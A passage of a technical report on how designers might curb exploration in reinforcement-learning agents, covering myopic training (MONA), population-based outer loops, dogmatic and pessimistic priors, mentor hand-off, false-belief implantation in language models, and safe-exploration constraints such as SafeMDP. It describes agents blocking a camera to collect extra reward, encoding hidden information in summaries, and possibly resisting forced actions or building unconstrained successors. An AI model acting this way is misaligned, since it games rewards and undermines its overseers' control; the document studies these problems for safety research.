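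The third setting was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode was supposed to end after one box, but if the agent used a box to block the camera, it could push in both. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, while MONA pushed in one box as intended. In another test, the researchers started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the policy stopped doing this during training. MONA's success therefore doesn't depend on the agent failing to discover the trick.

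None of these experiments required the agent to find anything out. The loan office experiment comes closest, because the summary determined what the agent would know when it made its decision. Ordinary training rewarded the agent for passing on a fact that would be useful later, and MONA did not, but the agent already had that fact. An experiment on information-seeking would have to make the agent give up some immediate reward to learn something, and vary whether the overseer approved of that choice.

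MONA can fail when approval is based on results instead of the overseer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan office by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting the copy decide on the loan, and using the outcome to score the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries again, even though its training was still myopic. By the same reasoning, an overseer who waits to see whether an experiment proves useful will reinforce successful experiments that they would have forbidden beforehand. In the extreme case, where approval equals the reward that actually follows, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

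Even with proper approval, MONA only stops training from adding an incentive to plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models produce coherent paragraphs although they learn to predict one token at a time, so myopic training doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A model that already searches files before it answers might keep doing so under MONA, unless searching lowers its immediate reward or the overseer disapproves.

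Lengthening the horizon in small steps is not a reliable compromise either. In the grid, agents with longer horizons generally blocked the camera more. But Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent earns 91 in total if it looks one step ahead and −91 if it looks two steps ahead, so the effect of a longer horizon can be hard to predict.

### Outer loops that reward patience

A designer can set γ to 0 and still get an agent that gives up reward now for reward later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 but raises the next one by 1:

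| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

A myopic agent should always defect, since that gives the higher reward in both rows. A patient agent would always cooperate and average 0 per step, compared with −1/2 for always defecting.

With a simple learning algorithm and γ = 0, the agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each agent's learning still ignored the future, but population-based training compared agents after their earlier choices had taken effect. Agents that had been cooperating had higher rewards by then, so it copied them.

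An outer loop could favour exploration in the same way, although Krueger and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose 100 myopic agents each face a separate copy of the two-option example with p = 0.1, and 50 of them try the new option. On average, five succeed and then earn 2 per step, while agents that stay with the known option earn 1. If the outer loop ranks agents by their latest reward, as it did in this experiment, the five successful explorers rank highest. The reward that the other 45 lost by trying the new option no longer affects the ranking. Over many such problems, the outer loop could spread a tendency to try new things that γ = 0 was supposed to prevent. Training several versions of a MONA agent and keeping the one that does best on long tasks is also an outer loop.

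Some algorithms fail without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained agents using Q-learning with γ = 0 and 10% random actions. In three of five runs, the agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its previous action usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. It can therefore estimate that cooperating is about as good as defecting, although defecting earns more at any given moment.

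As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from what it did. In most cases, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, but with ten agents and an outer loop that acted after every step, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made recommendations more accurate but also caused larger shifts in readers' interests.

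## A prior that makes every departure look disastrous

A shorter horizon removes the later rewards that make a discovery worth having. A designer could instead keep the horizon the same and change what the agent expects an untried action to do. If the agent thinks that any departure from its routine will probably ruin it permanently, it will expect to lose by exploring, and the more it cares about the future, the larger that expected loss will be.

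The clearest version of this idea concerns AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and that no computer can run exactly. AIXI's prior covers every world that a computer program could simulate, and it favours simple worlds by halving a world's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. AIXI is a Bayes-adaptive planner that maximises expected discounted reward under this prior. It has no curiosity reward, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

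How much AIXI explores therefore depends on its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a prior that can keep AIXI from ever exploring. They meant this as a criticism. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and an unlucky choice of language can produce such a prior. A designer who wanted less exploration could choose one on purpose.

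### Building the dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter call their construction the *dogmatic prior*, because fear makes the agent conform to an arbitrary rule. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a policy π that a computer program could carry out. It must give an action for every possible history.
2. Choose a small number ε, which sets how bad the agent's prospects must become before it may abandon π.
3. Add a trap world. While the agent follows π, this world produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that AIXI's ordinary prior gives them. From the first departure onwards, the reward is zero forever.
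4. Give the trap world a weight of 1/2 and multiply the weights of all the ordinary worlds by ε/2.

After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the trap world has probability 1/(1+ε) and the ordinary worlds share ε/(1+ε). With ε = 0.1, these are about 91% and 9%. The new prior rules nothing out, since every ordinary world keeps at least an eleventh of its former probability. Someone who only watched events would soon overcome this bias, because a few dozen observations can easily favour one theory over another by much more than a factor of 11.

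AIXI can't overcome this prior while it follows π, because the trap world gives each observation the same probability as the ordinary prior does. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the split at 91% to 9% even after a million steps. The agent still learns a great deal about the part of the world it sees, but nothing about whether departing from π is safe.

The rest of the proof compares the value of following π with the value of deviating from it, on a scale where 0 means no reward ever again and 1 means the largest possible reward at every step. Let V be the value of following π under the ordinary prior. The trap world copies that prior for as long as the agent follows π, so following π is worth V under the dogmatic prior too. Any other action has a 91% chance of being worth 0 and a 9% chance of being worth at most 1, so it is worth at most 0.09. If V is above 0.1, the best action is always the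 one π chooses.

The guarantee no longer holds once V falls to ε or below. Suppose the routine has broken down and now has an expected value of only 0.02, while some other action would be worth 0.5 in the ordinary worlds. Under the dogmatic prior that action is worth about 0.045, so the agent takes it, even though it believes the action is ten times as likely to lead to ruin as not. The prior therefore restrains the agent least when the routine is failing, which may be a dangerous time to experiment.

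Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a tidier proof that pairs every ordinary world with a matching one that contains a trap. Neither proof needs a prior as broad as AIXI's. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent with almost any set of possible worlds is vulnerable if someone can reweight those worlds freely. Their exception is an agent whose horizon grows without limit and whose prior contains only worlds in which it can recover from every mistake.

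### The trap in the two-option example

Suppose the untried option is good with probability 0.10, paying 2 per step, and a trap with probability 0.11, leaving the agent with nothing forever. Otherwise it is worthless, and the agent can return to the known option. A trial lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.8, as before. On each later step the agent can expect

0.10 × 2 + 0.79 × 1 + 0.11 × 0 = 0.99,

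which is slightly less than the 1 it would have had without the trial. The advantage of trying is therefore

−0.8 − 0.01 × γ/(1−γ),

which is negative at every discount factor. The known option pays 1 whether the other one is good, worthless or a trap, so the three probabilities never change. If the option is in fact good, the agent loses 1 per step for the rest of its existence and never finds out.

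Without a trap, this agent would try the option at any γ above 0.89. A trap probability of 0.05 raises that threshold to about 0.94, and 0.09 raises it to about 0.988. At 0.10 or more, the agent would not try the option at any γ.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with software for running small approximations of AIXI, includes a test of this kind. The agent started in the corner of a grid with no traps, but its prior gave the neighbouring squares a high probability of being traps. A trap would carry a penalty of 5 per step forever, and waiting carried a penalty of 1. The agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and collected no positive reward.

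### Confidence that evidence can erode

A prior can discourage exploration without containing a trap. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how well a product will sell at each of several prices. He found that a seller who experiments optimally may still never fully learn this, an outcome called incomplete learning. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the result to discounted bandits more generally. The result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a proof that the undiscounted form of the Gittins rule leads to complete learning.

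Bad luck alone can cause incomplete learning. Suppose an old treatment is known to work 50% of the time. A new one works 70% of the time, but the agent doesn't know this and initially considers every success rate for it equally likely. At γ = 0.75, the new treatment's Gittins index is 0.621, which is above 0.5, so the agent tries it. If the first patient doesn't recover, the index drops to 0.426 and the agent returns to the old treatment permanently. The agent therefore has at least a 30% chance of abandoning the better treatment.

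AIXI's ordinary prior can have a similar effect, which Laurent Orseau named the "good enough effect". According to Leike's thesis, Orseau proved that in some worlds a Bayesian agent eventually decides that further exploration isn't worthwhile. If a better opportunity opens up after that, the agent misses it. A designer could welcome the end of exploration, but would have little control over when it happened.

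An agent that is merely confident in its treatment will abandon it after enough bad results, while a dogmatic agent may keep using it. Suppose an agent trusts its current treatment as though it had seen 60 successes in 100 patients, when the true rate is 40%. At γ = 0.5, an untried treatment has an index of 0.559. Each new patient lowers the agent's estimate on average, and after about 27 patients the agent switches. A dogmatic agent with ε = 0.1 would learn the true rate equally fast but keep using the treatment, because 0.4 is above 0.1.

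An agent's own experience doesn't correct its pessimism about an option it never tries, but other people can. In the trap version of the two-option example, suppose a witness who is right 90% of the time reports that the option is not a trap. The probability of a trap falls from 0.11 to about 0.014. At γ = 0.95, the advantage of trying rises from −0.99 to about 1.07, so this single report is enough to make the agent try the option.

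The same report has no effect on the full dogmatic prior. In the trap world, departures lead to ruin only for this agent, and every observation, including witness reports, is as likely as it is under the ordinary prior. So if a thousand other agents take the option and prosper, the dogmatic agent can believe this and still expect ruin for itself. To make the prior resist such evidence, the designer has to instil a much stranger belief than "that option is dangerous", namely that it is dangerous only for this agent.

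### What the designer has to get right

The one real attraction of this prior is that nothing has to watch the agent or block its actions. Both options remain available, and the agent itself calculates that exploring is a mistake. Unlike deleting the curiosity reward, this prior acts directly on the motive for instrumental exploration. But a curiosity reward can outweigh it. With a trap probability of 0.11 and γ = 0.95, the advantage of exploring is −0.99, so a curiosity bonus of 1 is just enough to make exploring worthwhile again. A designer would need to delete the bonus as well.

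The trap's probability also has to be high enough for the rewards the agent considers possible. If a good result gave a reward of 3 per step instead of 2, a trap probability of 0.11 would no longer be enough, and the agent would try the option at any γ above about 0.89. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by assuming that rewards never exceed 1. A wide safety margin also gives the agent a reason to resist being made to take the option. With a trap probability of 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the agent expects a trial to lower its total return by 8.4, so it would give up nearly that much to stop anyone from forcing one.

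How well the agent performs depends on π. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI will follow a policy that repeats a loop, provided the loop yields some reward. Leike and Hutter also consider a task in which the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third digit right, AIXI copies it and averages 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. There is even a prior under which doing nothing is almost the best possible policy. A designer who already had a complete and satisfactory π could run it directly, without building an agent whose prior makes every departure from π look disastrous.

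A single departure that earns any reward would also disprove the belief, because the trap world predicts zero reward after every departure. A software fault or one random action could cause such a departure, and the agent would then explore as ordinary AIXI does. Deleting a curiosity reward doesn't have this weakness, because nothing the agent discovers will restore the deleted term. The prior wouldn't limit agents built to explore enough to escape any bad prior.

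### A prior that fears anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses pessimism deliberately, and its agent needs no chosen policy to conform to. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. The agent learns from experience to expect good rewards in familiar situations. When something happens for the first time, past data cannot rule out that rewards of −L will follow forever. If the agent gives this outcome probability x, its expected value is at most 1 − (L+1)x. For L = 1,999, a probability of 0.1% is enough to bring the expected value down to −1, at which point the agent hands control to a trusted mentor.

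Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if L is large enough, the agent's own planning will never be the first to cause an event that a short program can recognise. The required L doubles with each extra bit in that program, so protection against disasters that are hard to describe requires an enormous imagined loss. The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, which keeps it from achieving things its mentors could not. It might also build a successor that lacks this aversion. Like AIXI, the agent cannot be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments.

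This design requires the agent to hold a milder false belief than the dogmatic prior does. The agent has to believe that a terrible reward is possible, when its designers have arranged for it never to occur, but not that one particular set of actions leads to disaster.

### Giving a trained system a false belief

A designer can write a prior directly into a planner that keeps an explicit list of possible worlds, as in the grid experiment. A system that learns its model of the world from data has no such list. Its predictions about an untried action depend on its training data and how it generalises from them, so a designer has to change those instead.

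One technique is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a language model on thousands of machine-written documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 such documents for each. They then tested whether the model acted on the claim in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after being taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Most of the beliefs affected the model's work and survived four rounds of argument with a second model. When the researchers only asserted a claim in the prompt, the model often used it but gave it up when challenged.

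Claims that contradict basic knowledge held up less well. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A designer might well implant a plausible claim such as "This command permanently erases the backups", but "Any departure from your routine will ruin you forever" would probably hold up less well, because it conflicts with most of what a language model has read. Slocum and colleagues also didn't test whether a false fear stops a model from trying something that would help it.

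Retraining a model for every claim is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to believe whatever appears in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about claims it had never seen, the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt 86% of the time, up from 9% before training. The belief held up less well than one implanted by separate finetuning when a user replied that authoritative sources disagreed, which matters if a designer wants the belief to survive human testimony. But separate finetuning made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, so implanting a false belief about one danger could damage unrelated judgements.

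The designer would also need to know whether the model actually believed the claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a finetuned model may only be role-playing a model that believes the claim, and may stop doing so in another context. The most direct test is to offer the model the forbidden option in many settings and see whether it ever takes it, but this is safe only if the danger is imaginary.

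## Choosing for the worst plausible case

A designer can also discourage exploration without giving the agent any false beliefs, by changing how it chooses between plans. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps honest probabilities but judges each plan by how it would turn out in the worst world that is still plausible. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step it does the following:

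1. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of its world-models, which are complete descriptions of how observations and rewards depend on what has happened so far.
2. It ranks the models by probability and collects them from the top until their total probability exceeds β.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected return in any of the collected models.
4. It picks the policy for which this lowest return is highest.

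In symbols, with M for the collected set and V(π, ν) for the expected discounted return of policy π in world ν:

chosen policy = the π that maximizes [ min over ν in M of V(π, ν) ]

The agent is pessimistic only about which model is true. Within each model, it averages over good and bad luck in the usual way.

### A wasted step and a trap

Suppose the untried option in the two-option example is good with probability 0.6, worthless with probability 0.35 and a trap with probability 0.05. Trying it raises expected reward from 1 to 1.2 (0.6 × 2) on the first step, and from 1 to 1.55 (0.6 × 2 + 0.35 × 1) on each later step. Since expected reward rises on every step, an expected-reward planner tries the option at any discount factor.

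The table shows what the pessimistic agent does at γ = 0.95, where the known option is worth 20.

| β | Models collected | Worst-case return from trying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Good | 40 | Tries |
| 0.9 | Good, worthless | 19 | Refuses |
| 0.99 | Good, worthless, trap | 0 | Refuses |

At β = 0.9 the agent refuses to try the option at every discount factor, because in the worthless world a trial wastes a step and brings no later gain. It refuses however large the reward in the good world is, so the designer doesn't need to know the largest reward the agent might imagine, as they would with discounting. With the report's usual numbers, where the option is good with probability 0.1 and otherwise worthless, the agent refuses at every β.

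A large enough curiosity bonus can override the refusal, as it can with a pessimistic prior. The bonus for making the trial must exceed 1 at β = 0.9 and 20 at β = 0.99.

At β = 0.9, the agent's refusal doesn't depend on the trap, because the agent has left the trap out of the cases it considers. If the option were good with probability 0.95 and a trap with probability 0.05, the same agent would try it and accept a 5% chance of permanent ruin. A low β can even make the agent take risks that an expected-reward planner would refuse. If the option pays 1.5 per step with probability 0.6 and is otherwise a trap, its average payoff is 0.9, so the expected-reward planner refuses it. The agent with β = 0.5 considers only the good case and tries it.

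The choice also depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If six slightly different models of the good world had probability 0.1 each, the worthless world would rank first at 0.35. The agent with β = 0.5 would then refuse the original gamble, even though its overall beliefs would be the same as before.

### Looking before acting

The pessimistic agent still seeks some information. In the tiger problem, if its set includes both possible positions of the tiger, opening either door is worth 0 in the worst case. Listening first is worth −1 + 100γ, so the agent listens whenever γ is above 0.01, whereas an expected-reward planner listens only when γ is above 0.51.

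Pessimism therefore discourages experiments that might leave the agent worse off than its fallback, and can encourage checks that guarantee a better result. A certainty-equivalent planner gives up both the experiments and the checks. But a check has to be safe in every collected model. If the tiger attacked anyone who listened at the door in even one plausible model, listening would lose its advantage.

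### Handing over to a mentor

An agent that refuses every gamble could stay with a poor option forever, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor's policy in proportion to their probabilities, then calculates the return that policy would get in that world. If this return exceeds the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case return is zero. BoMAI instead defers to its mentor according to how much it expects to learn.

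Cohen and Hutter scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the known option is worth 0.5 and the new option is worth 1 if it is good. Suppose the agent has β = 0.9 and is sure that its mentor would try the new option and keep it if it was good. The agent draws the good world 60% of the time and finds that the mentor would do better by 0.5. It defers to the mentor when this advantage exceeds a random margin. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it is below 0.5 a quarter of the time. The agent then defers on 15% of steps, and the mentor will probably try the new option within the first ten.

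If the option turns out to be good, the agent takes it from then on. If it is a trap, the mentor has led the agent into it. If the agent were sure that the mentor would always choose the known option, it would never defer in this example, and neither would try the other option.

### Three theorems

Cohen and Hutter proved three main results:

- With probability 1, the expected return of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero.
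- With probability 1, the chance that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero.
- As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent is never the first to cause a given event. If the event ever happens, the mentor's action brings it about the first time.

The event in the third result can be anything that a program could detect from the agent's history within the designer's limits on time and memory. Nobody has to write that program or even know how to define the event. Pressing a certain button would qualify, and so might a disaster that no one has thought of.

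The proof uses a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, both fit the agent's observations equally well, so the twin's probability stays a fixed fraction of the true world's. The true world's probability is also unlikely to fall far, with at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever dropping to a hundredth of its starting value. If β is high enough, the twin therefore stays in the collected set. Causing the event then has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent either prefers another action or defers.

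The dogmatic prior contains a similar trap world, but its designer has to give that world most of the probability. Here a tiny probability is enough, because the minimum does not depend on how likely the worst case is.

It follows that, by the agent's own calculation of value, causing a new event can't serve any further goal. Cohen and Hutter prove this as a separate corollary. It applies directly to instrumental exploration, because a sufficiently pessimistic agent assigns no value to learning something if the only way to learn it is to do what has never been done.

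The agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1/2. Cohen and Hutter show that, for any β, the better action ends up making up more than half of the agent's history. Someone watching would eventually become 99% certain that the choices did not come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all.

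That observer's certainty is itself a new event, so for β near 1 the theorem implies that the mentor will probably take the action that makes it happen. The agent can thus create a situation the mentor would not have reached alone, and the mentor can then cause the event. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise this difficulty in their related design, where each mentor inherits the results of others' earlier actions.

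### What the guarantee requires

The bound on the third result shows how much pessimism is needed. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / (the twin's starting probability).

If the true world starts with a probability of 1% and the twin is a thousandth as likely, the twin starts at 1 in 100,000. Keeping the risk below 1% then requires a β of at least 0.9999999. If a long period of mentor-led actions first raised the true world's probability to 50%, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

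At such values the agent also has to consider many strange models. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, an essay describing a trainable version of the agent, gives the example of a world in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. If, for every action, there is a plausible account of how it ends badly, the agent can't act at all. The first theorem guarantees that the agent will eventually do as well as its mentor, but sets no limit on how long that takes.

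The theorems also assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption harmless by including every world a program could simulate, but then no computer can run the agent exactly. A smaller set may leave out the true world, and if none of its models contains a particular trap, no value of β will make the agent avoid it. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making (2025)* points out that the physical world is far more complex than any agent inside it. A common remedy allows for a fixed amount of error in the model, but this usually requires the model to be roughly right everywhere, and realistic approximations often fail outside familiar regions.

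Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed for this problem, lets a hypothesis leave some matters without probabilities. The agent averages over the probabilities it has and assumes the worst about everything else. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. In a test with unknown probabilities, its worst-case loss relative to the best policy was smaller than that of standard learners. So far it handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state.

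Exact planning is infeasible even with a short list of models. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm plans far enough ahead that later rewards barely matter, which means 90 steps for γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.01. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8 possible combinations per step and about 10⁸¹ possible futures over 90 steps.

### When extreme pessimism backfires

Heger had proposed a harsher rule in 1994. His learner keeps, for each action, the lowest return it has ever had reason to expect. This estimate can fall but never rise, so one unlucky outcome can lower it permanently. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Gaskett tested this learner in 2003 on a simulated cliff where moves had random results. The learner never reached the goal, and Gaskett found that its extreme pessimism could be "more injurious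 than beneficial".

This rule treats every possible accident as certain. If each route along a cliff carries some chance of a fall, all routes have the same worst case, and the learner has no reason to take the one that leads to the goal. Gaskett's variant weighted the worst and best next actions equally, and it sometimes reached the goal. Heger also proposed a milder rule that ignores returns whose probability is below a chosen threshold.

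Cohen and Hutter avoid part of this problem by taking the minimum expected value over models. If a fall loses 100 and its probability is 1 in 1,000 in every model in the set, it counts as an expected loss of 0.1. But when β is very close to 1, the set may include models in which a fall is certain, and the problem returns.

### Simpler and trainable versions

The main successor to this agent is Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent, which tries to avoid an imagined reward of −L. It maximizes ordinary expected reward, without taking a minimum over models, and its safety bound no longer depends on the probability of the true world. The bound also covers repeated events. If L is 100 times the value needed to prevent a first occurrence, the agent's own planning can't cause the event until mentors have caused it nine times.

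Unlike the 2020 agent, it has a guaranteed rate of learning, though the schedule behind that guarantee relies heavily on mentors. At γ = 0.95, scheduled exploration alone would still put mentors in control of about a third of steps around step one million and about 6% around step one billion.

*Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests approximating the worst case with a second network, called the adversary. The adversary learns a world-model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still fitting past data almost as well as the best available model. The permitted loss of fit serves the same purpose as β. The agent then trains inside this simulated world, where it can try new actions without doing damage. Adding data about harmless actions stops the adversary from making them look disastrous. The essay also proposes being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether the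 agent is lying. It gives no experimental results.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs, and it abstains when an input looks too unfamiliar. This only helps where doing nothing is safe, as it is for many decisions but not when driving a car at speed.

Pessimism is already common in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't test anything during training. An action that rarely appears in the records may look good only because of estimation error, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick such actions. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization (2020)* recommends acting as though the world were worse than the data suggest, within plausible limits. This reduces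 overestimates but increases underestimates, and the designer can set the degree of pessimism anywhere between none and full.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects exploration. The researchers trained several reward models on records from a slot machine with two arms. The records covered only one arm, which paid out half the time. The models disagreed little about that arm and roughly ten times as much about the other. The researchers then trained agents with a penalty proportional to this disagreement and let them play 100 rounds.

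With a large enough penalty, the pessimistic agent always chose the familiar arm. An agent with no penalty briefly tried the new arm and then kept whichever was better. It did slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when the new arm was bad and much better when the new arm was good. Neither agent had a curiosity reward, so this is direct evidence that a simple, computable form of pessimism can stop instrumental exploration. The test was very small, and nothing in it was dangerous.

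Ni and colleagues later built a larger system without such penalties. Across 33 standard datasets, it performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, because untried actions are most likely to be improvements there. Pessimism therefore limits performance more when the known behaviour is poor than when it is already good.

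The usual safeguard for language models is a penalty for drifting away from an earlier model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty is weakest in new situations. A well-calibrated imitator that has never seen a situation must give some probability to actions the people it imitates would never take, so an agent can take those actions while staying close to the imitator. The paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but this too is intractable.

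*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF (2025)* makes the reward estimates pessimistic instead. With an ordinary reward model, removing the drift penalty made the trained language model much worse. With a pessimistic one, the language model did better without the penalty, even though it moved far from where it started. Pessimism about rewards protected against reward hacking without keeping the model close to familiar behaviour, so it can't be counted on to limit exploration as Cohen and Hutter's agent does.

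## Constraints that confine exploration to states believed safe

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids untested actions because it calculates a low value for them. A designer can instead keep the calculations unchanged and forbid certain actions. In the two-option example, trying the new option still has an advantage of 1.1, but the agent can't try it until that option satisfies a safety rule.

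A constraint that confines exploration to states believed safe applies whatever the agent's reason for exploring. It makes forbidden actions unavailable, so a large enough curiosity bonus can't override it as it can override pessimism. The main difficulty is deciding which untried actions to allow. The constraints in this section depend on whether the agent could get back from a state, how close that state is to states already known to be safe, or how much harm the agent expects to cause. A later section covers constraints under which a human decides.

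### Going only where a return is likely

Many exploration algorithms have guarantees that assume an *ergodic* environment, where the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Physical systems rarely meet this assumption, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. For example, a robot helicopter can't recover on its own after a crash. In a non-ergodic environment, thorough exploration can destroy or incapacitate the agent. The next section discusses a theorem about this.

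Moldovan and Abbeel imagine an operator who recalls the agent at an unpredictable time. They call a plan for exploring *δ-safe* if there is some plan for returning such that

P(the agent gets back to its starting state after the recall) ≥ δ.

The probability is averaged over the worlds the agent considers possible, chance outcomes, and the time of the recall. Among the δ-safe plans, the agent picks the one with the highest expected reward. In the experiments, that reward included a curiosity reward.

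The original two-option example contains no danger, so this constraint would permit the trial. If the untried option had a 5% chance of being a trap, the constraint would permit the trial at δ = 0.9 but forbid it at δ = 0.98, however large the possible reward.

The constraint applies to whole plans because a list of safe places and actions isn't enough. If ice breaks on 1% of crossings, the agent has a 99% chance of surviving one crossing but only a 37% chance of surviving 100. The existence of a way back isn't enough either, because the agent may not know which way is safe. Suppose it knows that exactly one of two paths leads home from a valley and that the other is fatal, but not which is which. A safe return exists either way, but the agent has only even odds of choosing it.

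Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Their algorithm instead uses a quickly computed lower bound on the chance of return. It never accepts a plan that isn't δ-safe, but it may reject some that are. In one small grid, the bound implied a 40% chance of getting stuck, when the true chance was 20%.

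They then simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could easily enter craters it couldn't leave. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced the entropy, or total uncertainty, of its height map. Without a constraint, the rover promptly got stuck in a crater, and the reduction was only 3,214. With the constraint, the reduction was 7,680 with δ at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90, and 35,975 at 0.70. The safety constraint increased exploration by keeping the rover from getting stuck.

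The guarantee covers each plan separately, and the rover replans at every step. If it took an independent 2% risk 35 times, its chance of getting through all of them safely would be only about 50%.

### Expanding outward from known-safe ground

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the best settings of a machine or a medical treatment when some settings could do harm. Each setting x has an unknown safety score, which must be at least h. The designer supplies a few settings known to be safe and a *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance between settings. SafeOpt then certifies a new setting x′ if, for some setting x that it has already certified,

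l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h,

where l(x) is the lowest plausible score at x, given the tests so far. Suppose l(x) is 5, h is 2 and L is 1. Every setting within 3 units of x is then safe to try. If a test at the edge of that region gives a lowest plausible score of 4, the region grows by another 2 units.

SafeOpt tests only certified settings that might be the best or that are *expanders*, meaning that a good result there would certify new settings. Of these, it tests whichever it is most uncertain about. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which used a version of SafeOpt to tune a small drone, notes that the most uncertain settings are usually on the boundary of the certified region. The algorithm therefore does much of its exploring there.

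A drone's controller can switch from any setting to any other, but a rover has to drive between places. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted SafeOpt to this case. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a new place to the region it may visit only if the place passes three tests:

- The smoothness rule certifies it.
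- The agent can reach it in one step from the region it may already visit.
- The agent can get back to that region by a route made up entirely of certified places.

### The simulated Mars rover

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of 120 by 70 metres of real Martian terrain, divided into one-metre squares. At each step the simulated rover could move one square up, down, left or right. They modelled it on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30°. A steeper climb would fail and might damage the rover, so the safety constraint limited climbs to 25°, or about 47 cm per metre, to leave a margin of safety.

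The rover started on fairly flat ground, with a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave nearby. It didn't know the heights in advance. In each round it did the following:

1. It estimated the height of every square from its measurements so far, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives a margin of error for each estimate.
2. It certified every move whose climb would be within the limit even at the unfavourable end of the margin. It judged each direction separately, since a slope may be safe to descend and too steep to climb.
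3. It discarded any move that it couldn't reach or return from by certified moves.
4. Among the remaining moves, it found those that might certify new ones and chose the one it was most uncertain about.
5. It drove there by the shortest certified route, took a noisy height measurement and updated the model.

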